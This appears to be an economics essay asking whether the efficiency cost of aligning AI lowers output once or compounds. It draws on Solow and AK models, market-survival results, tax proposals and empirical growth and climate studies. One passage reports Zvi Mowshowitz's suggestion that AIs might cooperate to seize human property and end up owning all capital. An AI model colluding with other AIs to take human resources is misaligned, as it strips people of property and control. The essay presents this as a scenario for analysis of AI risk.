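Christiano's claim that unaligned AI gains only a "one-time advantage" by caring more about the distant future depends on the same distinction. Suppose there is no efficiency penalty and capital earns a net return of 10% a year for both sides. Humans reinvest a tenth of their return and consume the rest, so their capital grows by 1% a year. The unaligned AI reinvests everything, so its capital grows by 10% a year. If the AI starts with 1% of all capital, its share reaches half after (ln 99)/0.09 years, or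 about 51 years. After a century, humans hold about 1%.

In the Solow model, a tenfold difference in saving rates would eventually leave the humans with about 32% as much output per worker as the AI's economy, assuming a capital share of one third and equally advanced technology. Trammell uses the example of hammers to explain why the gap is limited. As long as hammers need workers to swing them, accumulating more hammers makes each one less valuable and labour more valuable, which limits how far the people who save most can pull ahead. Once machines no longer need workers, this limit disappears, and people who persistently save more than others keep pulling further ahead.

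Christiano's claim is right if each side divides its resources only once. Humans might put a tenth of their capital into a long-term fund, spend the rest, and reinvest everything the fund earns. The fund would grow as fast as the AI's capital, so the human share of long-term influence would stay at its initial 91%. But if humans consume nine tenths of their income every year, the claim is wrong, because they then reinvest a smaller share of their income than the AI does each year.

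The wording of Christiano's essay fits a single division. He counts only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, so people who care less about it make up a smaller part of the total. He cites an earlier post, *Why might the future be good*, which argues that more patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth. Their advantage compounds, but it is an advantage over impatient people, whatever their other values. Patient humans would gain on impatient ones just as the AI does, and would not fall behind the AI.

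The result therefore depends on how saving varies among humans. In each case in the table, humans as a group initially reinvest a tenth of their income. In the first case, every human reinvests a tenth. In the second, a tenth of human capital belongs to people who reinvest everything, and the rest belongs to people who reinvest nothing.

| Years | Human share if everyone reinvests a tenth | Human share if a tenth of capital belongs to full reinvestors |
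|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 25 | 91% | 95% |
| 50 | 52% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 91% |

A small group of very patient humans is enough to make the loss one-time, if they and their heirs stay patient. The earlier post describes why this has been difficult. Parents cannot pass on their values exactly, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. If 1% of the patient group's capital passed to impatient owners each year, the group's capital would grow by 9% instead of 10%, and the AI would catch up with it after about 229 years. This resembles the repeated failure to save that worried Dai.

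Patience would not protect the group from an efficiency penalty either. If the 10% net return is 15% output minus 5% depreciation, a 10% penalty would lower the group's growth to 8.5%. Its members already reinvest everything, so they could not make up the difference by saving more. The AI would catch up with them after about 153 years.

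## What happens when both kinds of AI compete in one market?

The two Solow economies had no trade, lending or migration between them. In practice, companies using aligned and unaligned AI would probably hire from the same workforce and sell to the same customers. The penalty can then reduce the aligned side's share of capital year after year, even while total output follows an ordinary Solow path.

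Separation protected the penalised economy by leaving it with more labour for each unit of capital, but in a shared market workers can leave. If aligned firms had more workers per machine than their rivals, an extra worker would add less output there, and the rivals could hire workers away by offering slightly higher pay. Returns to capital still diminish, but they depend on how much capital the whole economy has. If ownership shifts from the aligned side to the unaligned side, that total may not change, in which case the market return doesn't rise as the aligned side shrinks.

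### The cost of paying market wages

A shared labour market also makes the penalty larger for the owners of capital. With a capital share of one third, a firm that produces 100 units of output pays 67 in wages and leaves 33 for its owners. A firm with the same machines and workers but a 10% penalty produces 90. It still has to pay 67, because its workers could earn that elsewhere, so its owners get 23, or 30% less. They can reduce the loss a little by hiring fewer workers. If both firms pay the same wage and each hires the most profitable number of workers, their returns before depreciation are in the ratio

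aligned return / unaligned return = (1 − τ)^(1/α)

With a 10% penalty and an α of 1/3, the ratio is 0.729, a loss of 27%. If capital were the only input, α would be 1 and the loss would be 10%.

Suppose that population and technology together grow by 10% a year, owners of capital reinvest everything they earn, and workers consume their wages. Capital then grows at about 10% too, and the market return after depreciation stays close to 10%. The unaligned side earns that return, while the aligned side earns 9%. With depreciation at 5%, the returns before depreciation are 15% and 14%, and by the formula above, a penalty of only 2.3% would cause this difference.

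If the two sides start with equal capital, the aligned share falls from 50% to about 27% in 100 years and 12% in 200. Total output keeps growing at about 10% a year, with a slight gain as the more productive side's share of capital rises. The penalty therefore lowers the level of the economy's output but not its growth rate, while it does slow the growth of the aligned side's capital. Slower overall growth would delay the decline in the aligned share but not prevent it. If population and technology grew by 3% a year, the market return before depreciation would settle at 8%, and the aligned side's capital would grow about half a percentage point more slowly than its rival's.

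### What stops the fall

In that example, the aligned side's only income comes from its capital. Income that does not depend on accumulated wealth, such as wages or land rent, changes the result. Suppose each side also receives outside income equal to 0.5% of all the capital in the economy every year, and invests it. If the gap in returns stays at one percentage point, the aligned share stops falling at 29%. At that point the outside income adds 1.7% a year to the aligned side's capital but only 0.7% to the unaligned side's larger capital, which offsets the gap in returns. With outside income of 0.1% each, the aligned share would stop falling at 9%.

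The American economist Joseph Stiglitz studied the same force in 1969, in a Solow economy with many households. If all households earn the same wage and the same return, and all save the same fraction of their income, their wealth converges however unequal it was at first. In the earlier Solow example, an extra 100 units of capital earn a household about 13.3 units a year before depreciation, of which it saves a fifth, or 2.7. It would have to invest 8 to replace worn-out capital and keep its advantage in proportion to a growing economy. Relative to the economy, the advantage therefore shrinks by 5.3% a year and halves in about 13 years, the same speed at which a separate Solow economy approaches its long-run path.

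A penalty keeps the two sides from fully converging, but wages still limit how far the aligned side falls behind. In the table, each side receives half of all wages, both save the same fraction of their income, and the aligned side has a 10% penalty.

| Capital share of income | Aligned side's eventual share of capital |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 1 | 0% |

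Two separate Solow economies would also give the 46% in the first row, so wages can protect the aligned side about as well as separation does. As capital accounts for more of production, wages become too small a share of income to provide that protection.

An unaligned AI would earn no wages, which helps the humans at first. Suppose humans receive all wages, save a fifth of their income, and run their capital with a 10% efficiency penalty, while the unaligned AI reinvests everything. The AI's capital grows faster than the economy until the market return before depreciation falls to 8%, and then grows at the same rate as the economy. With a capital share of one third, humans end up owning 42% of all capital, compared with 50% without the penalty. With a capital share of 0.9, they end up with about 3% with or without the penalty. In this example, whether production still needs human labour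 matters far more than the penalty.

Stiglitz's result also depends on rich and poor households saving the same fraction of income. Bourguignon (1981), in *Pareto Superiority of Unegalitarian Equilibria in Stiglitz' Model of Wealth Distribution*, examined a convex saving function, in which each additional unit of income adds more to saving than the one before. A rich class and a poor class can then coexist permanently, even though an equal distribution would also be stable. In such an economy, a temporary penalty could leave the aligned side permanently poorer if it fell so far behind that it saved too little to catch up after the penalty ended.

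Humans might try to restore the protection of separate economies by refusing to trade with the unaligned side. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers the economic damage from such a break between countries. No country makes every product it needs, and essential steps in making semiconductors are spread across many places. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third, but he thinks a gradual separation is more plausible. Separation would help a penalised side only if its own economy still needed labour or another fixed factor. In two separate AK economies, its share would fall anyway.

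### Patience and survival

Households in Stiglitz's model save by a fixed rule, but people may save less when the return is poor. The British mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differ in how impatient they are, society will divide into two classes. The most patient would own all the capital, and everyone else would live at the lowest consumption they could bear.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this. The households in the model live forever, foresee future wages and returns, and cannot borrow against their future wages. A household builds up wealth when the return after depreciation is above its rate of impatience, and runs it down when the return is below that rate. Suppose one household's rate of impatience is 3% and another's is 4%. At a return of 4%, the first would keep saving, which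 would push the return down. The return can settle only at 3%, where the second household consumes its capital until it has only its wages.

A penalty has the same effect as impatience. If both sides have an impatience of 3% and depreciation is 5%, the unaligned side keeps investing until the market return before depreciation is 8%. With a 10% penalty and a capital share of one third, the aligned side earns 5.8% before depreciation and 0.8% after it. Its owners would keep their capital only if their impatience were 0.8% or less, so being as patient as the unaligned side is not enough.

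Households receive wages in both Stiglitz's and Becker's models, but they decide how much to save differently. In Stiglitz's model, a household saves a fixed share of its wages, say a fifth, regardless of the return, so it always owns some capital. Becker's household compares the return with its impatience and may sensibly decide to own none. Humans who wanted to keep a share of the world's capital might therefore have to commit to saving even when returns were low. Becker's result describes the steady state, though, and running down a large fortune could take a long time.

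Becker's impatient households keep their wages because they cannot sell them in advance. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied markets in which people can trade claims on income in every possible future. When these complete markets allocate consumption so that no one can gain without someone else losing, long-run survival depends only on how much people value future consumption and how accurate their beliefs are. The consumption of those who don't survive shrinks towards zero. An impatient worker can sell all future wages for consumption today, so wages no longer guarantee a minimum level of consumption. A fixed factor therefore protects its owner only as long as the owner doesn't sell it or borrow heavily against it.

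The efficiency of a person's own machines is not one of the two conditions. With complete markets, an owner facing a penalty could hold shares in other people's firms instead. Beliefs might still put the aligned side at a disadvantage. If an aligned AI had to wait for human approval before acting on new information, it would invest as though its forecasts were less accurate. All else equal, the market favours people who learn by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and who considered the truth possible from the start. Among them, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better still.

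In a later paper, also about complete markets, Blume and Easley show that the earlier conditions on patience and accurate beliefs are necessary for survival but not sufficient. When markets are incomplete, other preferences, such as willingness to take risks, can also affect who survives.

### Capital after full automation

In these results, the losers still have their wages unless they have sold the rights to them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen once machines could replace human labour throughout the economy. The paper is about inequality between people rather than between aligned and unaligned AI, but it concerns the same compounding differences in saving and returns.

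According to the essay, if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses of wealth, inequality would stop growing at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. (The coefficient is zero when everyone has the same income and one when a single person has all of it.) The essay predicts that inequality will instead keep rising, because richer people tend to save more and earn more on what they save. Large investors can buy into private firms that are closed to most people, and such firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

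Some people without inherited wealth now become rich through new companies. The authors expect this to end when the work of entrepreneurs is done by AI systems that owners can pass on to their heirs. Wealth would then go to those who started richest, saved most, could commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and took roughly the right amount of risk.

The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth, gives the right amount of risk here. For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each round, which makes it grow by about 2% a round on average. Staking 10% gives 1.5%, and staking 40% slowly loses money. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

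Rules that made an aligned AI invest too cautiously could therefore impose a compounding penalty. This is consistent with Blume and Easley's result that attitudes to risk do not determine survival in complete markets. Trammell and Patel hold saving rates equal, while people in Blume and Easley's model choose how much to save and can make up for lower returns by saving more.

Trammell and Patel also expect investing skill to stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget can buy equally good AI advice. With an alignment penalty, people who insisted on aligned advice would get worse advice for the same budget. If their investments earned 9% while those of people using unaligned advisers earned 10%, they would fall behind others with the same wealth and saving habits.

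Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that the essay moves too quickly from easier automation to an economy without labour income. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers, capital's share of income approaches 100% only if capital accumulates without limit. That requires the return on capital before depreciation to stay above depreciation plus impatience, however much capital accumulates. Scarce land or energy could prevent this. So could rapid progress, which raises depreciation by making old AI hardware obsolete. If depreciation is 30% and impatience is 3%, accumulation stops once the return falls to 33%, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

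Albrecht's objection gives workers more protection than it gives penalised owners, because Becker's economy also stops accumulating at a finite level and one household still ends up with all the capital. Faster obsolescence could even make the penalty worse. In an AK economy with a fixed output per machine, depreciation does not affect the gap between the two sides, but in Albrecht's steady state the market return before depreciation has to rise to cover it. An owner who earns 10% less before depreciation then loses 3.3 percentage points a year when that market return is 33%, compared with 0.8 points when it is 8%. If growth rates differed by the same amounts, the ratio of aligned to unaligned capital would halve every 21 years instead of every 87.

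In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that rising inequality follows from the premises of the essay he was answering, and called it "basic math". But he objected to the premises, which include humans remaining the main owners of capital and everyone respecting their property indefinitely. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital, because the best returns will go to the AIs that pursue them. If they can't, he thinks they will find it hard to do business at all. He also suggests that AIs might eventually cooperate to seize human property while respecting one another's.

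A commenter below Trammell and Patel's essay gave an economic reason to expect AIs to come to own capital without seizing it. Rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know more than humans about which ones were valuable. Human investors couldn't buy a representative sample of everything, so they would earn less. This penalty on returns would compound even if every court kept enforcing human property rights.

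### Could taxes replace wages?

Trammell and Patel recommend a global, progressive tax on capital. Even a flat tax would limit the fall in the aligned share. In the earlier example with returns of 10% and 9%, if a government taxed all capital at 1% a year and divided the revenue equally between the two sides, and both reinvested it, the aligned share would stop falling at 29%. Each side would receive 0.5% of total capital a year, as in the example with outside income.

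Enforcing the tax may become harder as growth speeds up. In the essay's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one country raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Albrecht adds that a worldwide tax would not solve the whole problem, because people can also avoid it by saving less. Wages would then fall because workers would have less capital to work with.

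The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead, which would not discourage investment. But an unaligned AI that reinvested everything would pay nothing, while humans would pay whenever they bought food or housing. Mowshowitz similarly argues that AIs do not consume in the ordinary sense and that such a tax would speed up humans' loss of control.

### Who owns the fixed factor?

Land, energy and minerals may be the only inputs that investment cannot multiply once machines replace workers. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and expect that share to stay low for a long time. The share would presumably rise towards 100% as solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Humans who kept all the natural resources but steadily lost their share of capital could therefore see their share of income fall to around 5% and later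 recover. They would have to refuse to sell in the meantime, even though buyers with more productive AI could afford to offer high prices.

A tax on land would let people share in the income from land without owning it. *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals* (Stiglitz, 2015) adds land to a model of saving and inheritance. In that model, a land tax lowers the price of land but leaves output, wages and capital per worker unchanged. If the government gives the revenue to workers, they save more and wealth becomes less unequal. The tax does not change the supply of land, so it avoids Albrecht's objection to taxing capital.

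Some natural resources have no owner yet. Forethought points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would also dominate economically. A lead in technology is normally temporary, because the leader eventually runs out of discoveries and the others catch up. If the leader claims most of the solar system before then, the others will catch up in technology but not in resources. Davidson's argument is about countries, but it applies equally to aligned and unaligned AI.

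How much the aligned side would lose depends on how the two sides divide the resources. Suppose a 10% penalty has lowered the aligned side's output only once, as it usually does in a Solow economy, to about 85% of its rival's. If each side claims resources in proportion to its output, the aligned side gets 46%. A small advantage in output might have a larger effect than that, for example because the first to arrive can keep others out. The table therefore assumes that claims are proportional to output raised to some power.

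| Power of output | Aligned side's share of new resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 20 | 4% |
| Winner takes all | 0% |

Davidson leaves open which of these cases is realistic. Other countries might resist a leading country that tried to take everything, since they would expect it to dominate them afterwards. The leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or it might claim everything first. If every side claims in proportion to its output, the contest preserves existing shares.

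Even in the proportional case, a temporary lag can cause a permanent loss. Suppose the aligned side is five years behind in an economy that grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. Its output is 61% of its rival's, so it would claim 38% of any resources that became available then. If it later caught up completely, it would still own only 38% of them. In a Solow economy where those resources were the fixed factor, its share of total output would eventually settle near 38% too. A treaty that divided the resources before either side could reach them would prevent this if the leading side kept to it.

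## What do past economies show about level and growth effects?

In the Solow model, an efficiency penalty lowers output once, while in the AK model it lowers growth permanently. Nobody has data comparing aligned and unaligned economies, but economists have tested the two models for decades on countries that differ in saving, schooling and climate.

Differences in saving are the closest parallel to a penalty. Besides directly lowering output, a 10% penalty acts like a lasting 10% cut in the saving rate. If countries that invest less fall further behind every year, a penalty would probably compound too.

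### Why some countries are richer than others

Mankiw and colleagues tested how well the Solow model explains differences between countries in income per working-age person in 1985. Their largest sample had 98 countries and left out those that depended mainly on oil. They also tested 75 countries with more reliable data and 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each country, they averaged investment and population growth from 1960 to 1985.

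In the sample of 75, these two variables alone explained 59% of the variation in income. But the estimated effect of investment appeared too large. It implied an exponent on capital of 0.59, while capital receives only about a third of income. With the exponent set to one third, the two variables explained 28% of the variation.

Adding human capital removed most of the discrepancy. Mankiw and colleagues used the percentage of the working-age population in secondary school as a rough measure of investment in skills. The extended model accounted for 78% of the variation among the 98 countries, but only 24% among the OECD members. In the large sample, the estimated exponents were 0.31 for physical capital and 0.28 for human capital. They add up to 0.59, less than the total of 1 that the AK model requires. With these exponents, a 10% penalty would eventually lower output by about 23%.

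This method assumes that a country's saving rate is unrelated to its other advantages, such as its institutions. If good institutions raise both saving and output, the method attributes some of their effect to saving and overestimates the exponents. That error would make the economies look more like the AK model than they are, so it can't explain why the exponents are so far below one.

Mankiw and colleagues also measured how quickly countries approach their long-run paths. In the simplest AK model, countries don't approach any such path, so initial income should not predict later growth. Among the 98 countries, those with low initial incomes did not grow faster on average. But once the economists accounted for differences in investment, population growth and schooling, countries closed 1.4% of the gap to their own long-run paths each year. The rate was 1.8% in the sample of 75 and 2.0% in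 the OECD. At these rates, countries close half the gap in 34 to 51 years.

Such slow convergence suggests that returns to capital diminish slowly. If population growth, technological progress and depreciation add up to 6% a year, a convergence speed of 1.8% implies a combined exponent of about 0.70. A 10% penalty would then eventually lower output by 29%, and most of that loss would take decades to appear.

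Convergence is consistent with some models that have lasting growth effects, because a gap in growth rates can shrink for years and still settle above zero. This happened in the earlier example where machines could fully replace workers. Poor countries can also catch up by copying foreign technology, whatever the returns to capital are.

### A gap that widened for a century

The longer record looks much more like a compounding penalty. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, cite historical estimates that the ratio of income per person between the richest and poorest countries grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. That is an average growth gap of about 1.3 percentage points a year for 120 years. Economists turned to AK models partly because poor countries had failed to catch up.

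Kremer and colleagues repeated the tests of the 1990s with 25 more years of data and found that incomes across countries had gone from diverging to converging. They compared growth over ten-year periods with income at the start of each period. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. At the later rate, a country with half the income of another grew about half a percentage point faster. Growth sped up in the poorer three quarters of countries during the 1990s and slowed in the richest quarter after 2000.

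Kremer and colleagues consider this inconsistent with AK models. Schooling, policies and institutions also became more alike across countries over the period, but in a world of separate AK economies that would not be enough to explain catch-up. A poor country that adopted a rich country's policies would only stop falling behind. To catch up, it would have to save more or produce more from its capital than the rich country did.

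In a published comment, *Converging to Converge?* (2021), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina disputed the finding. They argued that the apparent change came from leaving out country fixed effects, which are separate constants that capture everything about each country that stays the same over time. With these constants included, each country approaches its own long-run path at 10% a year or more, and has since the 1960s.

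Kremer and colleagues accept those estimates but think they answer a different question, because the constants absorb the differences between countries that they wanted to study. They also suspect that errors in annual data exaggerate the speed. If statisticians underestimate output in one year and get it right in the next, growth in the second year looks too high, as if the country were catching up. In any case, a speed of 10% is too fast for the Solow model, in which convergence can't be faster than population growth, technological progress and depreciation combined, or 6% a year in the example above.

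The economists disagree about whether poor countries as a group have begun to catch up, but both sides find that countries return towards their own paths, so neither set of estimates supports the simple AK model.

### Do lasting rises in investment raise growth permanently?

Hidden differences can always distort comparisons between countries. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, instead followed the same countries over time. If a lasting rise in investment permanently raises growth, growth should have risen wherever investment did.

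American income per person has grown at a steady rate. An economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to the data since 1880 and used it to forecast income per person in 1987 would have been off by only about 5%.

Investment in the United Kingdom rose from 12.1% of output in the early 1950s to 18.8% in the late 1980s. In an AK economy where capital is worth three years of output, roughly the American ratio, that rise would add 2.2 percentage points to annual growth, but British growth showed no trend between 1950 and 1988. Some of the additional investment may only have replaced equipment, which wears out faster than buildings. Jones therefore looked at equipment separately and found that spending on it rose from just over 4% of output to more than 7% in several large economies, while growth stayed the same or fell.

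Jones then used data on 15 OECD countries to estimate the effect of permanently raising investment by one percentage point of output. Growth increased by 0.8 points in the first year, and the effect was negligible after about six years. Output ended up about 1.1% higher. The Solow model gives 1.3% if the capital share is a quarter and 2% if it is a third, so the estimate is closer to a small level effect than any growth effect. This calculation assumes that the growth effect eventually fades and measures only how soon. In a separate regression without that assumption, Jones found no sign of a lasting effect.

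Six years is short even for the Solow model, where half of the adjustment takes 13 years or more. Investment and output both rise in a boom, so part of the first-year increase probably comes from the boom rather than from new capital. Jones tried to correct for this and still found that the effect lasted less than eight years.

The larger weakness is that growth rates are noisy. Jones found almost no difference between average American growth before 1929 and after 1950, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. In the earlier AK example, a 10% penalty lowered growth by 1.5 percentage points. A change of that size could have occurred in the United States without showing up clearly in a century of data. The evidence against the AK model comes mainly from the many countries where investment rose and growth did not.

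### A regression that allows both effects

Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2010), in *Capital accumulation and growth*, reached a different conclusion. Using data on 75 countries from 1960 to 2000, they found that countries that invest more have permanently higher growth in output per worker. The result held in the full sample and among non-OECD countries, but not among OECD countries, which were the only ones in Jones's sample.

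A draft of the same research, Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2004), explains the method. In simplified form, and leaving out random shocks, one of its equations is

g(t) = c + φg(t−1) + β[x(t) − x(t−1)] + θx(t−1)

Here g is growth in output per worker, x is the logarithm of the share of output that a country invests, and c is a constant. The number φ measures how much of one year's growth carries over into the next. The term with β responds to changes in investment, so a lasting rise gives growth a temporary boost. The term with θ responds to the level of investment, so a lasting rise adds to growth every year. If investment stays constant, growth settles at

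g = (c + θx)/(1 − φ)

Investment has only a level effect if θ is zero, and a growth effect if it is not.

According to Bond and colleagues, earlier tests often estimated this kind of equation with ordinary least squares, the usual method, which gives misleading answers here. Suppose a drought lowers a country's output for one year, so growth is low that year and high the next, when output recovers. Under ordinary least squares, the rebound makes it look as if growth does not persist, which can also distort the estimate of θ. To avoid this problem, Bond and colleagues used data from at least two years earlier to predict the variables on the right-hand side, and used only the predicted part of those variables in the estimate.

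The draft covers 98 countries from 1960 to 1998. A country that invested 21.6% of its output (the 75th percentile) eventually grew 0.92 percentage points a year faster than one that invested 13.5% (the median). Estimating a separate equation for each country gave a similar average effect of 0.78 to 0.87 points. In most versions, the effect was positive in about two thirds of countries, though the estimates were often too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

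This effect is large, but smaller than the AK model implies. In that model, if capital is worth three years of output, the same difference in investment should change growth by 2.7 points. By the draft's estimate, a penalty equivalent to a 10% cut in investment would lower growth by about 0.2 points a year. After a century, that would reduce output by a little under a fifth, in addition to any level effect.

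Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that causation may run from growth to investment, because companies invest more when they expect faster growth. Forty years of data can hardly distinguish a permanent effect from one that takes a century to fade. For example, with an exponent on capital of 0.95, the loss kept growing for more than 300 years in the earlier calculations.

The type of capital may matter too. *A panel Granger-causality test of endogenous vs. exogenous growth* (Hartwig, 2009) examined whether past investment helps predict later growth in 20 OECD countries. The results for physical capital favoured the Solow model, while those for human capital favoured models in which investment can raise growth permanently.

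### The same dispute about temperature

Climate economists disagree about whether a hotter climate lowers a country's output once or slows its growth every year. *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (Dell, Jones and Olken, 2012) compared hotter and cooler years within the same countries over half a century. It found that higher temperatures substantially reduced growth in poor countries, and that they might lower growth rates, not just the level of output.

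A single hot year shows how to tell a level effect from a growth effect. Suppose the heat lowers output by 1%. Growth is one percentage point lower that year in both cases, so the two can't be told apart until the following year. If the damage is a level effect, growth is then one point higher than usual as output returns to its old path. If it is a growth effect, growth only returns to its usual rate, and output stays 1% below the old path.

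A regression therefore has to include temperatures from earlier years, which economists call lags. In the simplest case of a level effect, the coefficient is −1 for this year's temperature and +1 for last year's. They add up to zero, so a permanent rise of one degree lowers output by 1% and then stops affecting growth. If the coefficients add up to −1, growth is one percentage point lower in every year at the higher temperature.

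*How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) extends this test to the realistic case where part of one year's growth carries over into the next. If the carry-over is 0.2, a level effect produces temperature coefficients of −1, +1.2 and −0.2 for this year and the two before it, which still add up to zero. An economist who leaves out the lags sees only the −1 and may conclude that warming slows growth permanently.

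Nath and colleagues criticize the best-known estimate of a growth effect, which Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published in 2015, because its main equation related growth only to the current year's temperature. When Nath and colleagues added earlier years' temperatures, these partly offset the initial effect. Burke and his co-authors had warned that level and growth effects were hard to tell apart.

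In 2021 Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton compared many versions of the equation by how well each predicted data they had not used to fit it. Nath and colleagues report that the version Newell's team preferred had only a level effect and implied that several degrees of warming would lower world output by 1% to 3%.

### Between a level effect and a permanent growth effect

Nath and colleagues found something between a level effect and a growth effect. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected rise of one degree lowered income per person by about 1.1% in the same year and left it about 1.7% lower five years later. Income showed no clear recovery within ten years. Such a lasting loss would suggest a growth effect if the temperature had returned to normal, but about a fifth of the original rise remained after five years and kept reducing income.

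One study added up the income lost over ten years and divided it by the total additional warmth over the same period. It found that each degree of permanent warming eventually lowers income in hot countries by about 5%. Growth slows for more than a decade while this loss builds up, then returns to normal.

They argue that growth returns to normal because countries share technology. In their model, a country's technology each year depends mostly on its own technology the year before, with a weight of about 8% on the world's most advanced technology. A lasting 1% loss in how efficiently the country develops and adopts technology then accumulates to about 12%, half of it within the first eight or nine years. If the weight were zero, the country would lose another 1% every year forever. The temperature data alone cannot rule out a weight of zero, so the argument also relies on other evidence.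 Countries that are one degree hotter are about 8% poorer on average, but between 1970 and 2019 they grew only 0.025 percentage points a year more slowly, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The table shows what each assumption implies for income in 2099 if the world warms by 3.7°C, compared with no warming. The last column uses the 2015 estimates by Burke and his co-authors.

| Region | Level effect only | Growth effect that fades | Permanent growth effect |
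|---|---|---|---|
| World output | −2.2% | −11.5% | −26.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −4.8% | −20.6% | −86.1% |
| Asia | −4.0% | −18.0% | −73.3% |
| North America | −1.4% | −9.6% | −20.0% |
| Europe | +0.4% | +0.6% | +96.6% |

Cold countries gain from warming in these projections, so a permanent growth effect nearly doubles European income while it eliminates most of Africa's. The middle column is also uncertain, because the loss of world output fell from 11.5% to 6.8% when Nath and colleagues controlled for worldwide trends differently.

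A large loss does not prove a growth effect, however. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimated that one degree of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run. They used changes in global temperature rather than each country's own because global temperature is more closely related to extreme weather. Per degree, their estimated loss is far larger than even the permanent growth effect in the table produces by 2099. Yet they interpret it with a neoclassical growth model, the same family as the Solow model.

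### Scarce labour and borrowed technology

The historical evidence mostly fits the Solow model, in which the loss happens only once. But that result depends on two conditions that roughly held in all of these countries. They needed workers to produce almost everything, and they could borrow technology from abroad.

Evidence from past economies is most useful for an economy in which AI still depends on human labour. In such an economy, the combined exponents of 0.59 to 0.70 imply that a constant 10% penalty on output would probably end up lowering the aligned side's output by about 20% to 30%. The loss would build up over decades if capital wore out as slowly as it has in the past. However, the exponents describe economies in which people did most of the work. They could rise towards one if machines took over that work, and twentieth-century data cannot establish how far.

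Borrowing technology may also be harder for aligned developers than it was for poor countries, which could adopt any foreign machine or method they could afford and learn to use. Aligned developers may have to do without some of their rivals' methods.

National statistics also don't show compounding that can occur within a single market, where the aligned side's share of capital may shrink while total output follows an ordinary Solow path. To detect the decline, an economist would need separate figures for what each side earned on its capital and how much it reinvested.

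## Would AI-run production remove diminishing returns to capital?

The exponents of 0.59 to 0.70 come from economies in which people did most of the work. Firms could buy more machines, but their investment could not increase the number of working-age adults. Machines that can do everything a worker does would change this, because factories could build more of them. Labour would become a form of capital, and the usual reason for diminishing returns would disappear.

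### When robots are worth building

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that makes this change on its own. Each unit of capital can serve either as equipment (E), which needs someone to operate it, or as a robot (R), which does the work of θ people. Output is

Y = (1 − τ)A · E^α · (L + θR)^(1−α)

With no robots, this is the Solow model. As equipment accumulates, each extra piece earns less and wages rise. Eventually a robot that earns a worker's wage is as good an investment as more equipment. This happens when

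K/L = (1/θ) · α/(1 − α)

The term 1/θ is the price of a robot that replaces one worker. If that price is $1 million and α is 1/3, investors start building robots once equipment reaches $500,000 per worker. From then on, they put two thirds of new capital into robots and one third into equipment, so new equipment always comes with the labour to run it. Output per unit of capital stops falling towards zero, and the economy comes to resemble the AK model. As before, it keeps growing only if it saves enough.

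This can happen even if robots never become cheap. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines that do all work can be built, whatever they cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

A 10% penalty on all production then slows growth permanently, from 10% to 8.5% in the earlier AK example. If the penalty affects only the work of robots, the aligned side needs 11% more capital per worker before robots are worth using. Its long-run output per unit of capital is 6.8% lower, so it grows at 9%. The loss is smaller because equipment works as well as before, but it still compounds.

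Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, also found that automation makes perpetual growth possible without technological progress. The model has traditional capital, which works alongside labour, and automation capital, which replaces labour. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that both kinds must earn the same return, since investors would otherwise hold only the kind with the higher return, and that this requirement invalidates Prettner's main results. The objection doesn't affect Trammell and Korinek's version, in which investors divide their capital so that equipment and robots earn the same return, and growth still continues indefinitely.

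### Fast growth with diminishing returns

Machine labour does not always produce an AK economy, even when growth is extremely fast. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) gives labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. These sum to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71%. Hanson chose a total below one to keep the estimates conservative and growth steady. The economy would become AK only if the exponents on all the inputs that investment can increase summed to one.

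Hanson assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. While people do the work, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines replace them, labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and growth rises to 45%.

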